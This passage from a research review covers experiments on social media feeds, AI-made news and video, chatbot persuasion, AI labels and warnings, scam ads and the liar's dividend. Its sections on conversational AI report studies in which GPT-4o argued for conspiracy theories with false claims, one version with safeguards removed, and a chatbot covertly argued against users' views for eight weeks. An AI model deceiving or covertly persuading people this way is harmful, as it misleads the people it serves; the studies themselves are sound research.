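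*Science* published a later version of the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Its results apply to people who follow politics on X from a computer, since the extension didn't work on phones and the researchers excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political. *Scientific American* reported that it is unclear whether the effects would fade or build up over time. The experiment also didn't test whether the hostile posts were true. Hostility and falsehood don't always occur together, since an accurate report that a senator took bribes could make readers furious with the senator's party and an invented story about a miracle cure might contain no hostility.

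Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm that X itself was using in 2023. At the time, users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two for about seven weeks, so some had to switch and the rest kept the feed they already used.

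Switching from the time-ordered feed to the algorithm moved opinions to the right, but switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Compared with people who stayed on the time-ordered feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky.

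Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain this. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Someone who returned to the time-ordered feed would keep seeing those activists' posts. This would also help explain why switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram changed so little in 2020. But people who had chosen the time-ordered feed before the experiment may also have differed in personality from those who hadn't, and may have reacted differently to the same posts.

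These shifts in opinion came without any detectable rise in hostility or fall in well-being:

| Change to the feed on X | Affective polarisation | Mood or well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts, one week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | Less anger and sadness while scrolling, no significant difference afterwards |
| More hostile posts, one week | 2.5 degrees colder | More anger and sadness while scrolling, no significant difference afterwards |
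| Algorithm switched on, seven weeks | No detectable change (measured together with party loyalty) | No detectable change |
| Algorithm switched off, seven weeks | No detectable change (measured together with party loyalty) | No detectable change |

Switching the algorithm off changed low well-being by 0.010 SD, and the published p value implies a plausible range of about −0.03 to 0.05 SD. Any improvement in well-being was therefore probably smaller than the 0.041 SD from leaving Instagram. The result for switching the algorithm on is less precise and is compatible with a decline in well-being of up to about 0.1 SD.

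X's algorithm showed Democrats slightly more conservative content than the time-ordered feed did. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts they saw in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the time-ordered one, which does not fit a simple filter bubble. However, the algorithm favoured activists from each user's own side. Posts from news organisations made up about 11% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 27% of the time-ordered one. Seeing fewer news posts could make it harder for users to check a dubious claim, but the researchers did not measure how many posts were false.

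### The collective trap

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation for why so few people leave social media if leaving makes them feel a little better. They may stay because everyone else is there, even if they would prefer that nobody was. This explanation does not depend on misinformation.

In the summer of 2023, the researchers asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students chose repeatedly between keeping their account and giving it up for various sums. A computer would generate an offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it if it was higher than their own price. Students had a reason to answer honestly because exaggerating could make them miss an offer they would have been glad to accept.

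Students then considered two larger plans, which would go ahead only if two thirds of the students at their university signed up. In one, the researchers would ask all the other participants to leave too, in exchange for money. In the other, one randomly chosen student would decide whether all the participants left together.

| Plan for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
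| A user leaves when others have also been asked to | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants leave, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participating users leave, as valued by a non-user | Would pay $65 | Would pay $39 |

The dollar figures are averages; 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave the platform they use. The Instagram figure for non-users comes from only 25 people. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), combines TikTok's users and non-users and finds that the average student would pay $43 to be rid of it on campus.

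Economists usually measure the benefit of a free product by asking how much people would need to give it up. By that standard, TikTok is worth $55 a month to each user. But the sum compares using TikTok with being the one person who doesn't, and leaves out what life would be like if nobody did. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the average user's position is −$24. Leaving alone would be $55 worse than that:

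−24 − 55 = −79.

The average user therefore stays on TikTok and loses $24 to avoid losing $79. For Instagram, the losses are $6 and $53. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, because it makes sense for a student to open the app every day even though the student would be better off if it disappeared.

Students most often said they kept using a platform they would rather live without because they feared missing out. Leaving could be hard even if students coordinated it. After others had been asked to leave, the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to leave as well, so many students would be tempted to stay or secretly return.

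To check whether students would say the same about any app, the researchers asked about navigation apps such as Google Maps and got a different result. On average, users wanted a large payment before they would agree to everyone losing access. The answers about TikTok and Instagram therefore don't just reflect a dislike of technology companies or of people staring at their phones.

The evidence that the trap exists is much stronger than the estimates of its size. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached agreed to take part, and those who refused may value the platforms more. The mass exit never took place because the researchers did not recruit enough students at any university, and participants in the Instagram study had put its chances at only about 45%. When asked a simpler question, whether they would prefer a world without the platform,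 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, which reverses the order of the two platforms. Some students might want a four-week break from TikTok across campus without wanting the platform to disappear permanently.

People may also stay on social media for reasons unrelated to their friends. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note in *Digital addiction* that many people spend more time on it than they would like, and describe a field experiment that tested how much of that use comes from addiction. A time limit on their own phone could help someone who can't stop scrolling at midnight, but it wouldn't help a student who stays on because they are afraid of being the only one to miss party invitations.

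The trap also affects how to read the deactivation experiments, which put people in the position the students most wanted to avoid, off the platform while their friends were still on it. Yet people who left Facebook felt slightly better. The students may have overestimated how much they would miss, or TikTok may matter more to a 20-year-old than Facebook does to a 45-year-old. If missing out did make some of the people who left Facebook unhappy, the benefit of everyone leaving together could be larger than 0.06 SD. No deactivation experiment has yet taken a whole campus or town off a platform.

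## Experiments with AI-made misinformation, labels and warnings

People believe news items made with AI about as often as items written by people, and whether an item is true matters much more to them than whether AI made it. AI has larger effects in conversation, where it can persuade people to adopt false beliefs or to give them up. Researchers choose every item in these experiments, so they know which ones are false and which are AI-made. Researchers who study whole platforms rarely have this information.

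### Belief in AI-made news

The largest of these experiments took place in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Stefkovics and Gere showed more than 27,000 members of online panels eight short news items about Russia's war in Ukraine. Four were written by people and four were made with AI, with two true and two false items in each group. Participants rated how real each item seemed and how likely they were to share it on social media.

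| Items | Rated mostly or completely real | Willing to share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 57% | 34% |
| False | 34% | 26% |
| AI-made | 47% | 31% |
| Human-written | 44% | 29% |

Belief was 23 percentage points higher for true items than for false ones, but only 3 points higher for AI-made items than for human-made ones. The way the researchers produced the AI items helps explain why authorship made less difference. They gave GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, an existing headline and asked it for a similar title, a few lines of text and a picture, so the AI version of a false story made much the same false claim as the human version. A reader who finds it implausible that Ukraine has sold its donated tanks, for example, will probably doubt the story whoever wrote it.

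*Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2024) tested falsehoods that AI had invented, whereas the earlier experiment had AI write and illustrate falsehoods that people had already thought of. The researchers asked GPT-4 for incorrect statements about Covid-19 and showed 988 Americans ten of them, along with ten false statements from people. Participants rated the AI's statements as less accurate but were about equally willing to share them. Six of the ten human statements came from fact-checking websites, which tend to examine claims that have already spread, so the AI's statements were probably being compared with some of the more widely spread human falsehoods.

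Stefkovics and Gere didn't ask participants who or what had written each item, so their results don't show whether people could have recognised the AI items if they had tried. In a much smaller study, *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 154 people rate how legitimate news fragments seemed and whether a person or a machine had written them. The participants made 918 judgements and, on average, gave AI-made and human-written fragments similar scores on both scales.

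In the European experiment, women, younger people and people with less education were worse at telling true items from false ones. So were people who did badly on a test of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as how many sheep a farmer with 15 has left if all but 8 die. Authorship made hardly any difference in any of these groups.

Participants also rated 43% of true items as mostly or completely unreal, a larger share than the 34% of false items they accepted. At that rate, someone who saw 196 true items a week, as in the earlier example, would doubt 84 of them. This overstates how much true news people would doubt in ordinary life, because the experiment removed the newspaper's name and other clues that help people recognise reliable news.

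The topic also limits how widely the results apply. By 2025 Europeans had been reading about the war for more than three years, and many knew that misinformation about it was common. They might be less wary of a fake video about a local school or a new diet. People in countries bordering Russia or Ukraine gave almost the same ratings as people elsewhere, but Stefkovics and Gere suspect that real posts, with familiar sources and political cues, would produce larger national differences.

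Stated willingness to share is a weak guide to what people do. A person's friends or boss won't see a survey answer but might see a real post, and the platform's algorithm affects how many people see that post. Belief is also a weak predictor of willingness to share. In Bashardoust and colleagues' data, the correlation was 0.16, so belief accounted for less than 3% of the variation. People may share a story they doubt because it is funny, or not share one they believe because they never post about politics.

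### Recognising AI-made pictures and videos

People's ability to recognise visual fakes varies widely between experiments. *Is this real?*, a review of earlier research, reports that people did no better than chance in some studies of still photographs of faces and were 60–65% accurate in others. AI-made faces often looked more real to people than photographs of real faces. For video, average accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%.

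Much of this research used fakes that are now old. *DF26* (2026) describes a test in which an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched real videos and fakes of different ages. They recognised 52.6% of the newest fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of those in two earlier collections. Their accuracy on real videos was 73–76% in all three.

The paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, overstates these results. The students labelled 52.6% of the new fakes as fake but only about a quarter of the real videos, whereas random guessing would have labelled about half of each as fake. They could therefore still tell the difference to some extent, although almost half of the new fakes fooled them.

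The students knew they were looking for fakes and could replay each video up to ten times, which few people do while scrolling through social media. But a social media feed also has clues the test lacked, such as comments from viewers who have recognised a fake.

Overconfidence may make the problem worse. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), participants rated their ability to recognise AI-made video, then watched 18 short silent videos about health, the environment or entertainment, half of them AI-made. For each, they said whether AI had made it, how sure they were and how likely they were to share it. People who overestimated their ability were more willing to share. This is an association, and it might only mean that some people are confident about everything and also like posting. The study also covered AI-made videos in general, not only false ones.

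### Arguing with a chatbot

Unlike a headline or video, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversations with two OpenAI models changed political opinions 41% and 52% more than written messages from the same models.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

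The researchers went to great lengths to help the human side. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues, paid each of them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They later invited the debaters back, showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, and let them try again. AI still won every comparison:

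| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it changed opinions no more than the coached debaters did. The limits cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of such claims closely predicted how far opinions moved.

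Those claims didn't need to be accurate to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants seemed largely unable to tell when claims were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

However, more claims may not always help. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI tried to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Telling it to be concise halved the length of its replies and cut the number of claims by about a third, but did not detectably weaken the effect. The effect shrank sharply only when the AI had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument. A conversation may need only a certain number of good facts, or the cut in claims may have been too small to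 matter.

AI also affects what people do. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to the comparison group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, but that effects on opinions and on actions were uncorrelated.

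Most of the change in opinion fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36–42% of the effect remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants made a new decision about four and a half months later.

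### Persuasion with and without deception

None of this means that AI deceived people on a large scale. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot that argues for more health spending by listing accurate figures on hospital waiting times is persuading readers, but if it makes up the figures, it is manipulating them, even if they reach the same opinion. The researchers in the debating experiments told the AI to supply information, some of which was wrong, but they weren't testing how well it could lie.

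Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, did test that, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for it or against it. More than nine in ten of the theories were false. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o:

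| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False share of its claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard version | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard version, with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

When GPT-4o was not told to be accurate, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at countering them. OpenAI's standard safeguards did not prevent this. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy theory, so the problem depends partly on what companies allow their models to do.

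Accurate information was more likely to change people's beliefs by a large amount, which the averages don't show. Of the people who talked to the version without safeguards, 16% moved at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. The AI that promoted conspiracies made many people slightly more suspicious, but it was less likely to change anyone's mind completely. It also had little effect on the practice social media posts that participants wrote, whereas the AI that argued against the theories made those posts considerably more accurate.

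Telling the AI to be accurate cut its ability to promote the theories by about two thirds. Accurate statements can still support a false conclusion. For example, a chatbot could correctly explain that aircraft sometimes release chemicals to make clouds produce rain, and leave the user to conclude that the trails behind passenger jets are a secret government programme. A fact-checker who examined each sentence separately might find no errors.

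The false beliefs were easy to correct. Right after the conversation, participants learned that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted the first AI's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant was 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That certainty rose to 99% after the deceptive conversation and fell to 10% after the correction. Outside a laboratory, few people who have been misled receive a personal rebuttal within minutes, and those who do can choose not to read it.

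### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, people agreed to discuss a particular subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, it secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

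Eight weeks of hidden argument changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation changed them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,050 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two of them would be about

1.96 × √(1/1,050 + 1/1,050) ≈ 0.09 SD.

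The real margin of error is probably smaller, because adjusting for people's earlier opinions can make such estimates more precise. Even so, the hidden persuasion may have had no effect. Even at the top of this range, it would have changed opinions by about 0.12 SD, only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

A likely reason is that people rarely brought up politics with the chatbot. Someone who uses it for recipes and cover letters may go weeks without mentioning economic policy. Velez and colleagues argue that experiments that require people to talk to a chatbot probably overstate the danger to democracy, because nobody has to debate politics with one in everyday use. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly asks why a technology that beats champion debaters in studies has had so little visible effect on real politics.

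The comparison may also overstate the open conversation's effect, which could fade within months, as it did for Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, whereas the hidden persuasion had eight weeks to accumulate or fade. The result is reassuring mainly about one kind of risk, because a fraudster or a swarm of fake accounts, unlike this chatbot, doesn't need to wait for the right subject to come up.

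### What labels do

Many governments want platforms to mark AI-made content. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested such a label in mid-2024 on 3,861 British adults from a probability sample. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page designed to look like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

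The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in six rating it one point lower. It also made people less interested in learning more about the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general worry about misinformation online.

Half of the participants first read a short explanation of what generative AI is and how news organisations increasingly use it. This weakened the label's effect, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Perhaps a label is less alarming to people who already know that AI articles are common. In mid-2024, about half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI in recent months, so the same label might matter less to British readers now if more of them have heard about it since.

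Labels like this show who made an item, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. In the European experiment, participants gave true AI-made items the highest ratings. If a label lowered belief in every AI-made item by the same amount, it would reduce belief in accurate reports as much as in false ones. Stefkovics and Gere cite research in which people distrusted headlines with an AI label even when a human had written them, because they assumed that AI had done all the work.

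Missing labels could mislead people too. Someone who learns to expect a label on AI-made content may assume that a video without one is real, a danger Wang and colleagues also raise. Unlabelled fakes could become more convincing as people trust the labelling system more. Most of the AI-made false posts in Science Feedback's samples had no visible label.

Labels lower accuracy ratings more than they reduce persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and the British label did not change support for basic income. Knowing that an argument comes from AI may even make people more receptive to it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought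 they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and they were more easily persuaded.

Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments with similar results. People who thought AI had written an opposing political argument were more open to it, more willing to share it and less hostile to the other side. This needn't conflict with the British result. A reader may doubt AI's facts in a news report but find its arguments less irritating than a neighbour's, because they don't see AI as trying to win.

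### What warnings do

Even a clear warning that a video is fake may not remove its influence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes a November 2022 experiment about a fictional suspect. Seventy-five people watched a deepfake of him confessing after a specific warning that it was fake, and 100 others watched a video that gave no information about his guilt. The warned group was still much more inclined to think him guilty, by 0.96 SD. Their average answer was close to "maybe yes", while the other group's was near "impossible to say".

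Some of the difference may come from the accusation rather than the video. Viewers of the fake confession learned that Carter was suspected of something, and might reasonably have wondered why anyone would fake a confession from an innocent man. Others may not have believed the warning. Under either explanation, a real person in Carter's position could still be harmed. For example, a teacher whose pupils circulate a fake confession could lose the trust of parents who know it is fake.

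Results on warnings about persuasive chatbots are mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief warning before the conversation gave people some protection. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their conspiracy beliefs, which still moved by 9.1 points on average. The two findings may be compatible, because the uncertainty is wide enough that the announcement could have reduced the effect by as much as 6 points or increased it by 2 or 3. People may also be less defensive about a conspiracy theory they only half believe than about their politics.

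Warnings can also make people less receptive to accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic policy misconception they held. Some first read a short warning that the chatbot was biased against their political party. This made the chatbot 28% less persuasive, and participants argued back more. A conversation that would normally have moved someone 10 points towards the right answer would move them about 7 after the warning. Politicians could therefore weaken accurate corrections by calling chatbots partisan, without disputing the facts.

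General warnings about fakes can affect trust in other information. Wang and colleagues cite research in which labelling one item as misinformation also lowered trust in unrelated information, but the AI label they tested themselves didn't increase general concern.

After Campante and colleagues warned readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung about AI-made images, the readers trusted the newspaper less but visited it more often. This makes sense if readers care about how much better one source is than another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning lowers a reader's trust in the newspaper from 8 out of 10 to 7.5, and their trust in random social media posts from 5 to 3. The newspaper's lead grows from 3 points to 4.5, so checking a story there becomes more worthwhile. But the experiment involved people who already read a respected newspaper. A warning might have a different effect on someone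 who distrusts all news organisations, because that person has no more trusted source to turn to.

### Effects on mood

Belief, sharing and political opinion are poor measures of well-being. Someone might calmly dismiss a fake report of a missile strike, or lie awake because of a true one. Participants in the European experiment said whether each item seemed real and whether they would share it, but neither answer shows how they felt.

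Some of the ratings suggest that misinformation from AI can be pleasant. Costello and colleagues' participants found the AI more collaborative and informative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one, and their trust in AI rose more. This is understandable, since they had chosen theories they thought might be true and the deceptive AI agreed with them. If the researchers had measured mood straight afterwards, the misled participants might well have been more cheerful than the others. Any harm could come later, for instance if someone convinced of a conspiracy argues about it with a relative or stops taking a medicine.

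A direct test would randomly assign people to see AI-made falsehoods, human-made versions of the same falsehoods, or equally alarming true stories over several weeks, and then measure their well-being. Comparing the first two groups would show what AI adds, and comparing the last two would show whether falsehood matters or whether frightening news is upsetting even when it is true.

Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, the improvement Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook, each group would need about

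2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.06² ≈ 4,400 people,

or about 13,000 in total. That is half the number who took part in Stefkovics and Gere's experiment, but those people read eight items in a single sitting, and a few minutes of reading would probably affect well-being much less than six weeks away from Facebook. Researchers would also have to tell participants at the end which stories were false. For some people this would be a relief, while others might feel worse for having believed them, so well-being measured after that point would partly reflect the correction.

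## Who gains, and whom the public blames

Companies, criminals, industries and politicians can all gain from misinformation, but the evidence is much stronger for financial gains, which leave records, than for gains in policy or votes. Intent, reach and effect each need separate evidence. Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, for example, had a clear purpose and an audience but no detectable effect. Someone can also gain without intending to deceive, as when a platform is paid for an ad it doesn't know is fraudulent.

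### Advertising money

The best-documented gain is Meta's income from scam ads. Two Reuters investigations from late 2025, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, draw on internal company documents. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products, would bring in about $16 billion that year, or 10% of its revenue. Meta also estimated that it showed users 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

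Dividing the second figure by the first gives a rough price for each showing:

$7 billion / (15 billion × 365) ≈ $0.0013,

or about $1.28 per thousand. At that price, a fraudster who takes $1,000 from each victim could cover the advertising bill with one victim for every 780,000 showings.

Meta did not make these ads, so the evidence of its intent is about what it was willing to tolerate. It banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. It charged suspects below that threshold more to win an ad slot. Higher prices should discourage fraudsters, but Meta also earns more from each scam ad that still gets through. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads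 with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months.

Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. Stone also denied that the 0.15% was a hard limit, and said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That could mean there were fewer scams, or that people had stopped reporting them. In 2023, Meta's own staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who sent users messages.

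Meta's business in China offers a rough test of whether the company could have stopped more of these ads. Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion on Meta ads in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. After the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, intervened, Meta told the team to pause and then disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back up to 16%. If sales had stayed at their 2024 level, the difference between 9% and 16% would be worth

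0.07 × $18 billion ≈ $1.3 billion a year.

Reuters reported that Meta wanted to limit the "revenue impact" of the crackdown. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

These sums don't separate AI-made ads from other ads, so they can't show how much Meta earns from AI-made misinformation. They also measure what fraudsters pay for ads, while critics of social media usually describe a different gain, in which false posts keep people scrolling and platforms sell ordinary ads alongside them. Fraudsters' payments appear in Meta's accounts, but the extra revenue from ordinary ads shown alongside false posts would have to be estimated.

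Some falsehoods may cost a platform money. In 2022, Meta staff warned that scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands could upset advertisers and reduce the time people spent on its platforms. Meta told its staff to focus mainly on those scams, which suggests it acted fastest where fraud threatened its other income.

### Money from scams

A fraudster's gain is easier to establish, even when very few people see the falsehood. In October 2024, hackers took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force. They posted a fake employment badge with her face on it and announced that she was now certified in cryptocurrency. Over the next few weeks, they claimed that she had become rich and wanted to give her friends the same opportunity.

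Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had worked with her, invested C$40,000 (about US$28,000) and lost it. At least four other military colleagues fell for the scheme. A police investigator helped trace C$65,000 of the stolen money to Nigeria, where the police couldn't recover it. The recruiter estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account before taking it down.

The intent and the effect are both clear here, although the audience was probably no larger than one woman's circle of friends. The recruiter herself lost no money and believed nothing false, but she cried when Lavery told her what had happened.

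The hackers needed only a stolen account, not AI, to deceive Lavery. He told Reuters that he had let his guard down because he thought he was talking to a trusted friend. AI could help other criminals imitate a friend's voice or keep up hundreds of such conversations at once.

Meta received no direct share of the hackers' proceeds. Nobody pays for an ad in a scheme like this, which Meta calls an "organic" scam, so a rule that made platforms repay their income from fraudulent ads would not have helped Lavery. In December 2024, Meta estimated that its users were exposed to 22 billion organic scam attempts a day.

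Meta's safety staff also estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. A British regulator linked the platforms to 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. These shares don't show how much fraud Meta's platforms added, because without Facebook some of these criminals would have found the same victims by phone or email.

### Policy advantage

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7 to 5 against a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 public comments opposing the plan. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, found that the comments had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public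 affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. Canary Media reported that the consultant who hired CiviClick had industry ties, and that environmental and health campaigners have asked officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake.

A comment written by AI can still express a real person's opinion. A landlord worried about the price of new boilers might have a program draft an objection before reading and sending it, much like signing a form letter. The comment becomes misinformation if the program sends it in the name of someone who never agreed to it. The board needed to know how many residents endorsed the messages, which it couldn't determine just from knowing that AI wrote them.

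Even if each of the 20,000 comments had come from a different resident, only about 1 in 850 people in the population would have commented. The agency received an unusually high number of comments, but they would have been a poor guide to what the public wanted.

The effect on the vote is also uncertain. If one opponent had voted yes, the result would have been a 6–6 tie, and a tied proposal normally fails, so the comments decided the outcome only if they changed at least two votes. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the comments "may have swayed" the agency. Board members could have had other reasons to vote no, such as the cost of replacing appliances. Klink's claim of credit is weak evidence, because taking credit for a victory also helps a consultant attract clients.

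A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reported that the oil company had given $150,000 to a group fighting rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The group claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay. Chevron paid about 5 cents for each home affected, so even a small chance of delaying the rules might have seemed worth the price.

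The payment shows that an energy company supported the campaign, but not that Chevron knew about or approved the use of AI that opponents have alleged. The group's claim of victory has the same weakness as Klink's. In both disputes, the beneficiaries of keeping gas appliances are easy to identify, but the link between the AI-written messages and that benefit is an inference.

### Political advantage

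Politics was the most common theme in the British sample that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied, but the subject of a fake doesn't show who made it or who gained from it. The fake video of George Freeman's defection might have made his supposed new party look more popular, but its maker might equally have wanted to embarrass him, or just to see whether anyone would fall for it.

Polls about AI ads in the 2026 midterms have a similar limitation, because an ad can fool people who still vote against the candidate who paid for it. To show a political gain, researchers would need to compare the votes of people who saw the ads with those of similar people who did not.

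A politician may also benefit from other people's fakes by dismissing real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend".

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. The experiments used four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, none of whom was in office or running for it. Some participants read a transcript of the remarks and others watched the video.

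In most of the experiments, participants then saw one of three versions, chosen at random. In the first, the politician did not respond. In the second, the politician said the story was false and stressed how hard it had become to know what was true. In the third, the politician also called it false but blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters. The researchers wrote both replies, modelling them on real politicians' statements. Finally, participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

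| Politician's claim | Change in support after a written story | After a video, February 2021 | After a video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true any more | +0.17 SD | No significant change | No significant change |
| My opponents are behind this | +0.21 SD | No significant change | +0.14 SD |

The figures for written stories combine four experiments. An increase of 0.2 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply disagreed that they would support the politician. Among those who also read a claim that the story was fake, 32–34% disagreed.

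Blaming opponents raised support for the politician by 0.28 SD within their own party and by 0.17 SD among supporters of the other party, where the researchers had expected little sympathy. On average, supporters of the other party moved from strongly rejecting the politician to rejecting them less strongly, and someone who makes that move would probably still vote for the other side. People from the politician's own party moved from neutral to supportive, which is more likely to matter in an election.

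The results for video were more reassuring, since the claim failed in three of four tests. People may find it harder to doubt what they have seen and heard. But the wording also differed, because the politician only had to deny that a written story was true, whereas dismissing a video meant alleging that someone had made a deepfake, which is a more elaborate story to believe. In the first experiment, the difference between text and video was only just statistically significant.

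The video results may also be out of date. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and only in the later experiment did a politician succeed in claiming that a real video was fake. That experiment ran just after the midterm elections, so stronger party feeling could also explain the change. Convincing AI video was still rare at the time, so the same claim is much more plausible today.

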